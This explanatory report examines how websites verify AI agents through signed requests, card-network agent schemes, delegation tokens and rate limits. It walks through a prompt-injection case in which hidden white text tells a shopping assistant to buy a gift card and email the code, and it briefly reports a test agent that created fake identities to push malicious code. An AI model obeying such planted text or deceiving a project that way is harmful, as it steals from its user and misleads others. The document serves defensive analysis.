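| Signed directory | Required if the site relies on the domain | Optional if the site fetches the keys itself |
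| Keys tied to one person | Forbidden | Discouraged |

The last change matters for agents that people run for themselves, because a person who signs with a personal key no longer breaks the protocol. Meunier and Major still explain that such a key exposes its owner's identity and makes tracking easier.

The September draft also contains contradictions. It requires every signature to have an expiry time, but the signatures in its example of a rented browser have none. It forbids sites from following redirects automatically when they fetch keys, but elsewhere advises them to limit how many they follow. It also shows the same public key with two different codes, although the code depends only on the key. These errors are easy to correct, but a developer who copied the examples could produce signatures that a strict site would reject.

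### Who uses it

Developers are already building tools for signed requests, though the standard isn't finished. The September draft lists eleven tools that sign requests, including a browser extension, add-ons for popular scraping software, and libraries in Python, PHP and Ruby. It lists only three that check signatures: one for Cloudflare's platform and one each for the web servers Caddy and Apache. Cloudflare hosts the code for its platform's tool and the Caddy one. A restaurant that runs its site on different software would have to write its own code to check signatures or leave the checking to a network.

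These are mostly developer tools, so the list isn't a count of the companies that sign their traffic. OpenAI had documented signatures for ChatGPT Agent by the end of 2025. Meunier and Major report that deployed systems still send the Signature-Agent header in an older format, without a label, which means some operators were signing real traffic by September 2026. They let sites accept that format, but operators must now send the new one.

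Signed requests are still a minority. Meunier and Major state that most HTTP requests carry no signature, but don't estimate the share that do.

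## What a valid signature proves and what it leaves open

Suppose the restaurant's server receives a request for its list of free tables, signed with a key from assistant.example, and every check succeeds. According to Meunier and Major's August 2026 draft, the restaurant then knows that the request came from a holder of a key that assistant.example publishes. The same is true of any other request that passes the checks under that address, so the restaurant can keep a record of how assistant.example behaves.

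Even this claim was slightly too strong, because if somebody captures a signed request and sends it again, the copy passes the check without coming from a key holder. In the September version, Meunier and Major claim only that a key holder "signed the covered message" and add that others can still replay it.

The claim also holds only if the site has linked the key to the address, normally by fetching the operator's directory. Anyone can write assistant.example in the Signature-Agent header, just as anyone can write Googlebot in the User-Agent header. Under the draft, a site must not base any policy on the address until it has made this link. The rule covers penalties as well as favours, because otherwise a scraper could send thousands of badly signed requests under a competitor's address and get the competitor blocked.

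### Who runs the agent, and whether to trust it

A valid signature links a request to a web address but doesn't show which company controls that address. Anyone can register an unused domain for a few pounds and publish a key there. To conclude that a particular company runs the assistant, the restaurant needs separate evidence that assistant.example belongs to that company, perhaps from the company's documentation or a contract.

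Domains can also change owners. If the company lets assistant.example lapse and a stranger registers it, the stranger can publish a new key at the old address. To the restaurant, this looks like an ordinary key change, so the stranger inherits the assistant's good record. Rented IP addresses have the same weakness.

Even if a restaurant knows which company sent a request to its website, it may not know which of the company's bots sent it. Meunier and Major advise operators to give different agents separate keys and directories. If an operator signs everything with one key, the restaurant can't use the signature to admit the operator's booking assistant and block its training crawler.

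Knowing who the operator is also doesn't show that it is honest. A scraper can buy a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly. Companies that sell signature checks sometimes blur this distinction. DataDome, for example, tells customers that once it has authenticated an agent, "guesswork and impersonation are eliminated", but its *Web Bot Auth and Know Your Agent* acknowledges that a verified identity can't guarantee good behaviour. According to the company, people have used agents built on platforms from OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta to attack websites and create fake accounts. DataDome sells protection against such attacks, but its point holds however common they are. An honest operator can have dishonest customers, and it signs requests for Nadia and for a tout with the same key.

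A valid signature also doesn't show that anyone authorised the request. The signature on the £80 deposit payment is valid whether or not Nadia agreed to it, and a request for photographs that the restaurant doesn't let agents copy still passes the check. The protocol has no rules for authorisation or delegation, so the restaurant has to enforce its own.

An operator can add a header that describes the purpose of a request, such as "booking for a customer", and sign that as well. A valid signature shows the restaurant receiving the request that a key holder made the statement and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the statement is true. Meunier and Major accept that information of this kind is only as reliable as the party providing it.

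### Why a hijacked agent still signs correctly

Suppose the assistant reads a page of restaurant reviews that contains an instruction in white text on a white background. The instruction is for any AI assistant to buy a £200 gift card from a well-known shop and email the code to a certain address. Nadia wouldn't notice it, but her assistant reads the page's text, and a language model can mistake text on a page for instructions from its user. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection.

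If the assistant obeys, its software creates a purchase request and signs it like any other. The shop finds a current key at the operator's real address, a fresh nonce, and a signed digest that matches the £200 in the body. The signature is valid because nobody forged it or altered the request. The attacker changed what the assistant decided to do before it signed. Under the September draft, the agent has access to the signing key when it makes a request, and the protocol doesn't cover how a user directs the agent.

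A shop can put itself at risk by skipping its usual fraud checks for signed requests from reputable operators, because an attacker then gains more by hijacking one of those operators' assistants than by building a new one.

Operators can reduce the risk with precautions outside the signature itself. One is to hold the private key in a separate program, so that hidden text can't make the model reveal it. That program would still sign whatever the model sent it unless it also applied limits, such as refusing any payment that Nadia hadn't approved. The shop can't tell from a signature whether the operator applies such limits. Replacing the key wouldn't stop bad requests, because the assistant would sign the next one with the new key.

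The signature is still useful afterwards. The shop can show the operator which request its key signed, and the operator can search its own records for the page that misled the assistant. If the request had come from an anonymous browser in a data centre, the shop might not know whom to contact.

### How someone else can pass as the operator

An impostor who can't forge a signature may be able to copy one from a server that relays the site's traffic, or from logs that record the headers. Suppose the assistant requests the list of free tables, signing only the restaurant's name and the assistant's own address, with a signature that lasts 24 hours. During that time, someone who copies the signature headers can attach them to a request that reserves every table on Saturday, and the restaurant will attribute that request to the assistant's operator.

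The operator can prevent this by signing more of the request, including the body, but the protocol doesn't require it. Some of the draft's test examples cover only the site's name and the operator's address, and they expire in December 2124 so that they don't go out of date. Meunier and Major warn developers not to copy those settings.

Even when a signature covers the whole request, a thief can resend an exact copy, which could charge Nadia another £80. A site can stop such copies by tracking nonces, but this is hard if it has servers in London and Sydney, because both have to check and update one shared list. If each keeps its own list, the thief can use the same signature once in each city. According to the draft, when a shared list is unavailable, a valid signature is no evidence that the site has detected or prevented a replay.

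The temporary passes that busy sites may issue can give a thief access for longer than a stolen signature would. If the restaurant's pass lasts a week, a thief can exchange a stolen signature that expires in 30 seconds for a week of access. Meunier and Major therefore want the pass to expire no later than the signature and to allow nothing that the signature didn't cover.

A scraper can also claim another operator's address if a site looks up the key by its code alone. In June, Meunier and Major still allowed this. Since August they have required sites to look up the address and key together, but all three signature-checking tools listed in the September draft joined the list before that change. The tools may follow the new rule anyway, but a site that uses one should check.

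None of this helps against a thief who has the private key, because the thief can sign new requests with fresh nonces. Suppose someone steals the operator's key at 9 a.m. on Monday, and the operator notices at 3 p.m. and removes the matching public key from the directory. If the restaurant last fetched the directory at 2 p.m. and keeps its copy for 24 hours, it will accept the thief's signatures until 2 p.m. on Tuesday, 29 hours after the theft and 23 hours after the operator removed the key.

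The protocol gives the operator no way to revoke the key at every site that holds a copy. The operator could tell sites in advance to keep the directory for only five minutes, but each busy site would then fetch it up to 288 times a day instead of once. A thief who also knocks the directory offline may be able to use the key for longer, because sites keep their stored keys when they can't reach the directory.

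Meunier and Major describe short-lived signatures as the only remedy that works faster than removing the key, but this is true only of captured signatures. Someone who steals the key can keep making signatures and choose when they expire.

A key is also easier to steal if it is stored in many places. If the operator's private key were in the app on every customer's laptop, any customer could try to extract it and then sign as the operator. The operator can avoid this by signing on its own servers or by giving each copy of the app its own key, but sites could use a separate key to track the customer who has it. Meunier and Major recommend a separate key pair for each automated client, which at least limits what a thief can do with one stolen key.

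Finally, without stealing anything, an impostor can register a similar name, such as asistant.example, and publish its own key there. Its signatures are valid because it controls that address. Meunier and Major point out that an address doesn't show that its owner is "the same party everyone knows about".

Software with a list of approved addresses won't confuse the two names, because the protocol requires an exact match once both addresses are in a standard form. The person who decides which addresses to approve could still confuse them. The restaurant's owner might glance at a report, see thousands of correctly signed requests from asistant.example, and approve it without noticing the missing letter. The protocol can't correct her mistake, so the software will then accept correctly signed requests from that address.

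### What a missing signature means

According to Meunier and Major, a site can't tell from a missing signature whether the sender is a human or a machine, or whether it is evading anything. Nadia's browser doesn't sign its requests when she visits the restaurant's page herself. An old link checker whose developer has never heard of Web Bot Auth doesn't sign either, and neither does a scraper that poses as Chrome. Meunier and Major's draft doesn't require sites to treat unsigned requests differently, and they deny that it gives sites grounds to.

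A site learns little from a missing signature while few bots sign. Suppose bots make 60 of every 100 requests and sign six of them. Bots then make 54 of the 94 unsigned requests, or 57%, compared with 60% of all requests. If almost every bot signed, a missing signature would be stronger evidence of a human. But operators who wanted their bots to pass for human would then gain more by not signing, so the evidence would be weakest against the bots that sites most want to find.

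A missing signature is more informative when the visitor also claims a name. If an operator has announced that its crawler signs every request, an unsigned request that uses the crawler's name is suspicious. Even then, a server between the crawler and the website may have removed the signature headers. The draft discourages this but can't prevent it.

Sites should be just as careful when a check doesn't succeed. If a site blocked every unverified request, an outage at the operator's directory could shut out Nadia and all the operator's other customers.

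### A scheme for agents that want recognition

Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them from one request to the next. The operator of such a client has a reason to keep its address, because its good record would not carry over to a new one. They don't try to stop an operator from abandoning one address and starting again at another.

An operator with a bad record has an incentive to abandon the address it signs under. If the restaurant blocks scraper-one.example, the operator can register scraper-two.example and return with valid signatures and no history, or it can stop signing. Running many addresses at once might also get it a larger share of the site's capacity. Blocking an address therefore works best if the site trusts a new address no more than an anonymous visitor. Otherwise the operator can regain its privileges by buying another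 domain.

Voluntary signing doesn't stop an agent from hiding its identity. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a test agent that created several fake identities to push malicious code into a public software project. However, the institute had given the agent internet access and switched off the developer's cyber-misuse filters.

The table sets out what a site can conclude from the presence or absence of a signature.

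| Inference | Is it warranted? | What more the site would need |
|---|---|---|
| A holder of a key from this address signed the covered parts | Yes, once the site has linked the key to the address | Nothing |
| The key holder sent this copy of the request | No | A nonce that the site accepts only once |
| The sender is the same party as last time | Usually | Assurance that nobody has stolen the key or taken over the domain |
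| A particular company runs the agent | No | Independent evidence that the company controls the address |
| The operator is honest | No | A record of its conduct, or someone to vouch for it |
| The principal authorised the request | No | Verifiable evidence of what the principal allowed |
| The agent is following its user's wishes | No | The user's confirmation of this particular action |
| An unsigned request comes from a human, a bot or an evader | No | Other evidence, such as the visitor's behaviour |

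## Know-your-agent schemes and naming the principal

After the restaurant checks the signature on Nadia's deposit, it still doesn't know whether the operator is honest, who the customer is or whether she agreed to pay. Several companies offer to answer these questions through know-your-agent (KYA) schemes. The name comes from "know your customer", the identity checks banks make before opening an account. In a KYA scheme, a company the restaurant already trusts vets the agent, and the purchase includes evidence about the customer and her permission to buy.

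Visa and Mastercard run the best-known schemes. They have a head start because restaurants already take their cards, and the banks that issue the cards have checked who their customers are.

### Agent cards that nobody vets

An operator can also describe its agent without anyone vetting it. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose a "signature agent card", a small file that the operator publishes on the web. It can give:

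- a name, a web page about the agent and a contact address
- the names that the agent uses in the User-Agent header and looks for in robots.txt
- whether a user's request starts each visit (`fetcher`) or the bot scans sites by itself (`crawler`)
- what the operator will do with the data
- how many requests to expect, such as 10 a second on average and 100 at most
- where to find the agent's keys

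Nearly all of this is optional. A card that a site fetches from the web must contain its own exact address, so an unaltered copy on another domain fails the check. As of June 2026, the engineers hadn't settled the format of the two entries about request rates.

Their registry lists the addresses of such cards and could be a public file on GitHub. Operators supply all the information on their own cards, so a tout could describe a bot that hoards tables as a booking assistant. A registry would help the restaurant find that description, but not verify it.

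### Getting into Visa's registry

Agents need Visa's approval to join its registry. Visa (2025) announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare, on 14 October 2025. Agents join through the Visa Intelligent Commerce programme, a Visa spokesperson told Digital Transactions. According to Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce*, an agent's operator registers its public key, which Visa publishes in its own directory.

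Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* calls the admitted agents "Visa-approved". Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants that also covers Visa and American Express, lists what the networks' certification checks. The agent must:

- confirm who the consumer is and get her explicit authorisation before buying
- pay with tokens, never with the real card number
- record and pass on exactly what she asked for
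- follow privacy law and the network's rules on data

None of these is a test of whether hidden text on a web page can hijack the agent, so an approved agent may still buy the £200 gift card.

The networks' directories also change what a merchant can learn from a signature. Under Web Bot Auth, a site recognises a bot by the address where its keys are published. Mastercard's sample request gives the address of Mastercard's directory, so a site following this rule would treat every agent in the scheme as the same bot. The site can tell the agents apart by the codes that identify their keys, but a code changes whenever an operator replaces its key.

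### The marker for browsing or paying

With each request, a Visa-approved agent signs the site's name, the page's path, the signature's start and expiry times, the key's identifier, the algorithm, a nonce and a tag. Visa requires the nonce, which is optional in Web Bot Auth.

The tag is `agent-browser-auth` when the agent is browsing and `agent-payer-auth` when it is paying. The signature covers the tag, so someone who intercepts a browsing request can't relabel it as a payment. Sites can also treat the two differently. A restaurant, for example, could let approved agents read its list of tables but ask their users to pay in person.

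The merchant, or the content delivery network in front of it, checks the signature against the registry, as VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* explains. Mastercard advises merchants to reject any signature valid for more than eight minutes and to remember each nonce for that long. Web Bot Auth recommends a much looser limit of 24 hours.

Visa describes its protocol as aligned with Web Bot Auth, but the two aren't interchangeable. The September 2026 draft of Web Bot Auth requires the tag `web-bot-auth` and a signed Signature-Agent header. A tool that follows the draft strictly would therefore ignore a signature with one of Visa's tags.

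### Recognising the customer and checking the payment

A Visa-approved agent can send the restaurant two further sets of data, one about Nadia and one about her payment. Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce* sets out the format of each.

The customer data includes an ID token, a short statement signed by Visa that identifies Nadia. It can also include details such as her location, device and loyalty number. The agent signs all of this with the key it used for the request and repeats the request's nonce, so a thief can't attach Nadia's data to a different request. The restaurant checks that the nonces match, the agent's signature is valid, and the ID token came from Visa and hasn't expired. It can then look up Nadia in its own records.

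These details don't all deserve the same trust, because Visa vouches for Nadia's identity, but her location may come only from the agent. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) also allows an agent to pass on her email address and phone number if she consents, or a reference number for a card that the merchant already has on file.

To pay, the assistant types a token into the restaurant's ordinary card form. The token has the same format as a card number, but Visa can limit it to one merchant, one amount or a short period. The assistant separately sends a signed hash, a short code computed from the card number, expiry date and security code that it meant to enter. The restaurant computes its own code from the details in the form. If a malicious script on the page has swapped in another card number, the two codes differ and the restaurant should decline the payment.

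This hash doesn't include the amount, so the codes would still match if somebody changed £80 to £800. Only a limit on the token or a refusal by Nadia's bank would stop the payment. When the agent pays through a direct connection instead of a form, it signs a complete payment object.

Mastercard tells merchants to skip the comparison of nonces when payment data arrives without a signed request. A thief who copied the payment data could therefore send it again without a signature. The restaurant would notice only if it kept its own list of used nonces or if the token worked only once.

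### How Mastercard, Skyfire and Google differ

Mastercard's Agent Pay works much like Visa's scheme. Mastercard certifies the agent, hosts its key and issues an ID token for the customer. According to the payments company Eco, the payment token is tied to a particular agent and to a policy the customer sets, with terms such as a spending limit, the kinds of shop allowed and an end date.

Lohe and Allen describe both networks as marking whether an agent is browsing or paying. But Mastercard gives only one tag for its scheme, `Agent-pay-auth`, which agents use for both browsing and paying. Code in Mastercard's guide would also block the guide's own sample request. The request carries Mastercard's tag and lasts an hour, but the code accepts only Visa's tags and a maximum of eight minutes. A merchant who copied the code could turn away genuine customers.

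Skyfire, an American start-up, published the KYAPay token format in 2025. A KYAPay token can contain identity details, a payment or both. The identity details can cover the agent, the platform that runs it and the person or company behind it. A merchant that trusts the issuer, typically Skyfire itself, checks the issuer's signature on the token. The merchant learns more than it would from an operator's signature, but depends on how carefully the issuer checked the identity details.

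Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which dates from 16 September 2025, focuses on permission. Its specification requires two signed authorisations, called "mandates", for an agent to make a purchase, one for the checkout and one for the payment. The agent drafts both and obtains the signatures through a "Trusted Surface". Ordinary code must check the mandates, even if the party checking them is itself an AI agent. This is a sensible rule, because hidden text can mislead a language model but doesn't affect how ordinary code compares a price with a spending limit.

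| Scheme | Who vets the agent | What carries a signature | What the merchant learns | Who bears a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | Requests, customer data and payment data | That Visa approved the agent, whether it is browsing or paying, and who the customer is if she agrees | Whoever would bear it under ordinary card rules |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Mastercard | The same | The same, except whether the agent is browsing or paying | Whoever would bear it under ordinary card rules |
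| Skyfire KYAPay | The token's issuer | The token | Details of the agent, its platform and its principal | Depends on the payment method |
| Google AP2 | No central body | The two mandates | What the customer authorised | Depends on the payment method, with the mandates as evidence |

### One deposit from Nadia to her bank

Suppose Nadia has a Visa card and her assistant belongs to Visa's scheme. The £80 deposit then goes through these steps:

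1. Nadia adds her card to the assistant and confirms her identity, for example with a fingerprint. The operator gets a token from Visa in place of the card number.
2. The assistant reads the restaurant's page of free tables with a browsing signature. The restaurant's content delivery network checks the signature with the key from Visa's directory.
3. Nadia approves the £80. The assistant fills in the form with her name and the token, signs with the paying tag and adds the payment data.
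4. The restaurant checks the data and sends the token to its payment processor.
5. Visa exchanges the token for the real card number and asks Nadia's bank to approve the payment.

| Party | What it learns | What it doesn't need |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Nadia's identity, her instructions, every restaurant the assistant tried and the price | Her card number |
| Content delivery network | Which agent visited which pages, and whether to browse or to pay | Nadia's identity, though it may see this if it decrypts the traffic |
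| Restaurant | That Visa approved the agent, the booking details, and Nadia's ID token if the assistant sent one | Her card number |
| Visa | The card, the restaurant, the amount and the use of an agent | The date of the meal or the nut allergy |
| Nadia's bank | The same as Visa, and who Nadia is | The same |

The operator learns the most, and merchants' checks don't limit how it uses that information. Visa learns little about the nineteen restaurants the assistant only looked at, if they store Visa's keys rather than fetching them again for each visit.

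The bank can tell that an agent made a payment only from the agent's token. The card networks therefore don't let agents pay with a card that a merchant already has on file, even when the agent has logged in to the customer's account. Mastercard explains that the bank couldn't apply its controls for agents to such payments.

These checks protect merchants from bad agents, but a fake merchant could still cheat Nadia, because her assistant may not notice an extra letter in a restaurant's web address. The card networks are developing a register of genuine merchants that agents could check, though it isn't compulsory.

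### Who pays when the agent is wrong

A merchant normally has to return the money if a cardholder proves that somebody else used her card online. Her bank usually bears the loss instead if it confirmed her identity through 3-D Secure, which sends a code or an app notification during an online payment. An agent generally can't complete that step, so Mastercard advises merchants to skip 3-D Secure for certified agents or to accept that it will fail. Mastercard says the usual rights to dispute a payment still apply.

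A merchant who follows this advice could lose 3-D Secure's protection unless the network has a special rule for agents' tokens. The merchant should ask its payment processor about this before changing anything. It still has Mastercard's assurance that the agent confirmed Nadia's identity, but that doesn't determine who refunds her.

Disputes about an agent's mistakes are harder. If the assistant books the wrong Saturday, nobody has stolen Nadia's card and the restaurant has done what the assistant asked. According to AP2's summary, payment systems built for humans leave it unclear who is liable when an agent acts. American Express has gone furthest in answering this question. According to Mastercard, American Express's Agent Purchase Protection covers cardholders for losses from a registered agent's errors.

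Mastercard's *Developer Playbook on Preparing for Agentic Commerce* warns that open-source agents that people run themselves, such as OpenClaw, lack the purchase protection of certified agents. It still urges merchants not to block them, because many belong to real customers.

### Launches and claims of use

Mastercard announced Agent Pay on 29 April 2025 and opened it to all its US cardholders that November, according to Eco's *Mastercard Agent Pay Explained*. In April 2026, American Express released its developer kit and Visa began a pilot of Intelligent Commerce Connect, which Visa planned to make generally available in June.

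In its spring 2026 guide, Mastercard claims that certified agents' purchases "are processing in production today". It says it has completed such purchases in Thailand and Latin America, but not how many. One of its examples is a payment with the bank Santander. According to KYE Protocol, a website about a rival approach, both companies called that payment a pilot and not a commercial rollout. A completed pilot payment shows that the technology works, but not that customers use it.

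Mastercard's guide also cites Visa as saying that 47% of American shoppers use AI agents for at least one shopping activity, and that agents will make millions of purchases by the 2026 holiday season. The 47% could include people who ask a chatbot to compare products and then buy one themselves. The purchase figure is a forecast by a company that earns money from card payments. The firms' announcements are weak evidence that many people buy through these schemes, though they are good evidence that the schemes exist.

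### Proving what Nadia allowed

A token with a spending limit shows only that the card network will let an agent spend up to £100. To prove to the restaurant that Nadia wanted a table for eight, her assistant needs a delegation, which is a verifiable statement that a principal has given an agent limited authority.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues, 2025) describes one method, which builds on OAuth and its extension for logins, OpenID Connect. It uses three signed tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third, the delegation token, refers to both and sets out what the agent may do and for how long. The restaurant would check that all three are genuine, that the visitor is the agent named in the delegation, and that an £80 booking is within its limits. If Nadia gave her instructions in ordinary English,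 software would first have to turn them into precise limits, because "somewhere nice, not too dear" can't be checked automatically.

Mastercard and Google have designed something similar for payments. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* is a draft standard, at version 0.1, for evidence that an agent stayed within the limits a person set. Legal Context Protocol, an independent website, describes its three layers:

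1. Nadia's bank signs a statement that links her to her card. It lasts about a year.
2. Nadia signs the limits, such as up to £100, restaurants only, until Saturday. If she is present for the purchase, this lasts about 15 minutes. If the assistant will act alone, it lasts between a day and 30 days.
3. If the assistant acts alone, it signs a record of what it did, which lasts about five minutes.

Each party can see only the parts it needs. The signer replaces each entry with a hash computed from the entry and a random number, then signs the list of hashes. To prove the £100 limit, Nadia's software sends the restaurant that entry and its random number. The restaurant recomputes the hash and checks that it is in the signed list. The software can withhold the other entries.

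This would help with the gift card. Nadia's limits cover only restaurants, so the shop or the card network could refuse the purchase. But if a hijacked assistant paid £90 to a fraudulent restaurant, the signatures would all be valid and the payment would be within her limits. Narrow limits reduce what an attacker can take, but a principal who has to approve every detail gains little from having an agent.

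The value of the evidence also depends on what Nadia saw when she signed. If the assistant showed her £80 but asked her to sign for £800, the record would wrongly count as proof of her consent to the higher amount. AP2's Trusted Surface is useful only if the assistant can't alter what appears there.

### Chains across several companies

Nadia's assistant may pass work to other agents. Suppose it asks a restaurant-finding agent at a second company to book a table, and that agent uses a payment agent at a third. Nadia set a limit of £100 and the assistant passed on a limit of £80, but the payment agent presents one of £800. The restaurant should be able to see that someone between Nadia and itself raised the limit.

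Reece (2026) concludes in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that no widely used system lets the restaurant do this by itself. Existing systems work best inside one company, or between companies that have agreed in advance to trust each other. The restaurant has no such agreement with most of the companies whose agents might visit. Verifiable Intent, as described above, doesn't solve this problem because its third layer covers one agent's action, not a series of agents.

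The restaurant could ask Nadia's operator to confirm each booking, but this would slow bookings down and make them fail whenever the operator was offline. It would also show the operator where each of its agents' permissions was used. If the restaurant checks documents sent with the request, it may not know that Nadia has withdrawn her permission. If it also checks a list of cancelled permissions that it refreshes every hour, it could still accept a booking up to an hour after she cancelled. Reece accepts that speed and freshness conflict, and asks for a known limit on the list's age, beyond which the restaurant should refuse the booking.

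The chain must also keep Nadia's identity fixed. Otherwise, an agent with permission to change bookings might change another customer's. Reece wants the restaurant to check both that the agent may change bookings and that this booking is Nadia's. Giving the agent all of Nadia's permissions wouldn't be a good remedy, because anyone who hijacked it could then do whatever she can.

For serious actions, such as large payments, Reece would also require a human to approve the exact action. No agent in the chain could remove this approval, and it would work only once. A merchant with servers in two cities would then have to make sure the same approval couldn't be used once in each.

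Reece's document is a list of requirements from one consultant, not an agreed standard. *Principal Agent Protocol (PAP)* (Baur, 2026) offers a design in which people sign mandates that agents can pass on, with no central registry, so it doesn't depend on Visa or Mastercard. But a mandate signed with a key that Nadia made herself shows only that the key's holder agreed. The restaurant would still need someone to confirm that the key is hers or that she can pay.

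### Whether the agent should name Nadia

Merchants want to know who their customers are. Mastercard mentions using this information for loyalty points, recommendations, personalised prices and finding out which advertisements led to a sale. The European Commission, in paragraph 31 of its guidelines, wants agents to tell people whom they act for. But the Web Bot Auth draft discourages keys tied to one person because they make that person easier to track.

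Separate credentials for the operator and the principal remove much of this conflict. The assistant can sign every request with a key that its operator uses for all customers, so the twenty restaurants it looks at learn nothing about Nadia from the signature. It sends her credential only to the restaurant where she books. Visa's and Mastercard's formats allow this because they keep customer data separate from the request's signature.

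The separation works only if the assistant holds back Nadia's credential until she needs it. The networks also let agents identify customers while browsing, so that merchants can show personalized prices. Restaurants might offer 10% off to customers who identify themselves, which would give Nadia a reason to do so at all twenty. A restaurant might also quote her a higher price if its records show that she never haggles.

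Restaurants could also combine their records on Nadia if her credential contained the same identifier everywhere. Mastercard's ID token is compatible with OpenID Connect, which lets an issuer give each merchant a different identifier for the same person. That would be a stronger safeguard than the request in Mastercard's guide that merchants use the identifiers only for their intended purpose.

Often the restaurant doesn't need to know who Nadia is. To take a deposit, it needs to know that a real cardholder has authorised £80 and that somebody can trace her if there is a dispute. A credential could prove this without revealing her name, and her bank could identify her if necessary. This would address the Commission's concern about accountability, but it might not satisfy the wording of paragraph 31.

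The manager who reads the email about nuts doesn't see these credentials either. She sees only what the assistant writes. For a question about the menu, describing Nadia as "a private customer" ought to be enough, since she hasn't committed to anything and a food allergy is information about her health.

Separate credentials help least when people run their own agents. If Nadia runs OpenClaw on her laptop, she is both the operator and the principal, so a key that identifies the operator also identifies her. Her agent could use a new key for each restaurant to prevent tracking. But a restaurant that saw a new key couldn't link it to any earlier visits, and no card network would have vouched for that key.

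## Whether identified agents can be rate-limited fairly

The restaurant's last question about Nadia's assistant was how much of the server it may use. Meunier and Major expect signatures to help. In their August draft, a site that receives too many requests can set a separate rate limit for each operator's address. The argument for doing so has three steps:

1. Bots overload a site because the site can't tell them apart.
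2. Once they identify themselves, the site can count each sender's requests.
3. If every sender has the same limit, each gets a fair share.

### Whether anonymity causes the overload

A server can protect itself from overload without identifying its visitors, by refusing all further requests once it reaches capacity. It needs identities only to choose which visitors to refuse, for example to turn away a scraper that has already fetched a million pages so that someone requesting their first page can get through.

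In *Add support for new global API limits* (2026), Wikimedia announced limits for all its APIs, which programs use to fetch data from Wikipedia and its sister projects. It said growth in automated requests since 2024 had created an unsustainable load, and it wanted to reduce the share of API requests from unidentified senders, then around 33%.

Anonymity is therefore part of the problem, but Wikimedia also wants to stop high-volume commercial users from putting undue load on its servers. Identifying these users doesn't reduce that load unless someone also limits how much they can request.

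Identifying bots can increase the load on a site's servers. Wikimedia used to advise bots not to log in, because its servers could answer more logged-out requests from stored copies. It now advises them to log in. It doesn't expect this to add much load at current levels of use, but plans to spend a year improving how it stores responses for logged-in users.

### What the site counts

Wikimedia hosts many volunteers' tools on its own cloud service. Under the new limits, all the tools that didn't log in would have shared one allowance, because their requests reached the counter from a single IP address. One busy tool could have used it up for all the others. Wikimedia's developers chose to count requests by User-Agent name instead, assuming that no tool on the service would send random names to get a fresh allowance each time.

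That assumption is reasonable for volunteers on Wikimedia's own machines, but not for the whole web. Signatures make the assumption partly unnecessary. If a site counts only requests signed with a key from assistant.example, a scraper can't use up the assistant's allowance by using its name. But the scraper can still sign requests under any number of its own addresses.

Some requests also take more work to serve than others. Wikimedia therefore asks programs to run no more than three requests at once, and it limits some actions separately. For example, most of its projects allow logged-out users eight edits a minute.

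### Fair among whom?

Suppose a site can answer 1,000 requests a second. Operator A's assistant has 900 users there and operator B's has 100, and each user wants to make as many requests as possible.

| Rule | Operator A | Each of A's users | Operator B | Each of B's users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per operator | 500 | 0.56 | 500 | 5 |
| Equal shares per user | 900 | 1 | 100 | 1 |

If the site divides its capacity equally between operators, each of B's users gets nine times as much as each of A's. Nadia would get faster service by switching to the less popular assistant.

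Giving each operator an equal share makes more sense for requests whose results can be shared among users. If an operator has 900 users who all want to read the same menu, it can fetch the menu once and show it to everyone, but it has to make a separate booking for each user who wants one.

To give every user an equal share, the site has to know how many users each operator has, but it can't see them. It could ask the operators, but B would gain by overstating its number. If B claims 900 users, the site gives each operator 500 requests a second, and B's 100 real users again get five requests a second each. The site could instead require a separate key for each user, but Meunier and Major discourage keys tied to one person. Even if the operators reported honestly, Nadia would get two shares if she used both assistants.

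The choice matters less when some users need few requests. If each of B's users wants only one request a second, B needs 100 of its 500 and the site can give the other 400 to A. All 1,000 users then get one request a second, even though the site started with equal shares per operator. Network engineers call this way of dividing capacity max-min fairness.

Sites often don't want equal shares anyway. Wikimedia wants to give preference to humans and to traffic that serves its mission, so it sets different limits for different kinds of visitor. As of March 2026, its provisional limits included these:

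| Visitor | Requests per hour |
|---|---|
| Program identified only by its IP address | 500 |
| Browser whose user hasn't logged in | 1,000 |
| Bot that logs in | 10,000 |
| Bot that a wiki's community has approved, or a program well known to Wikimedia | "Very high" |

Shopify, which hosts online shops, similarly bases rate limits on signatures. According to its *Bots and agents should identify themselves via Web Bot Auth*, unsigned bots get the strictest limits on its shops' pages, signed bots qualify for higher limits, and operators that need even higher limits can apply for them.

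Such tiers give a bot's owner a good reason to identify it, but also a reason to do so under several identities. A Wikimedia bot that logs in gets 20 times the allowance of an anonymous program. If its owner could open ten accounts without anyone connecting them, the bot would get 200 times the anonymous allowance.

### One bot under many names

Suppose n parties use a site that divides its capacity equally among identities. One party has s identities and everyone else has one. There are n − 1 + s identities in all, so this party gets s/(n − 1 + s) of the capacity.

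If capacity is split equally among identities and 100 parties have one identity each, each party gets 1%. If one of them uses ten identities instead, it gets 10/109, or 9.2%, and the other 99 get 0.92% each. They may not notice, since each has lost only about a twelfth of its share.

To find out when splitting stops paying, compare the party's share with s + 1 identities to its share with s:

```
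(s + 1)/(n + s) − s/(n − 1 + s)

  = [(s + 1)(n − 1 + s) − s(n + s)] / [(n + s)(n − 1 + s)]

  = (n − 1) / [(n + s)(n − 1 + s)]
```

With 100 parties, a party's second identity adds 0.98 percentage points to its share of capacity, and its eleventh adds 0.83. The gain shrinks because each new identity also takes capacity from the party's earlier ones.

Let V be the value to this party of the site's whole capacity for a month, and c the monthly cost of an identity. If half the capacity is worth half as much, and so on, another identity is worth buying as long as:

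```
V(n − 1) / [(n + s)(n − 1 + s)] > c
```

The left side is largest when the party has one identity, so if a second identity isn't worth buying, no later one is either. A party therefore never gains by splitting if c is at least V(n − 1)/[n(n + 1)].

Suppose, using invented prices, that the site's whole capacity is worth £10,000 a month to a scraper. A second identity is then worth £98 a month and requires only a domain, which costs £10 a year, or 83p a month. The scraper should keep buying domains until it has 991. That gives it 91% of the capacity, worth about £9,090 a month, for about £826 a month.

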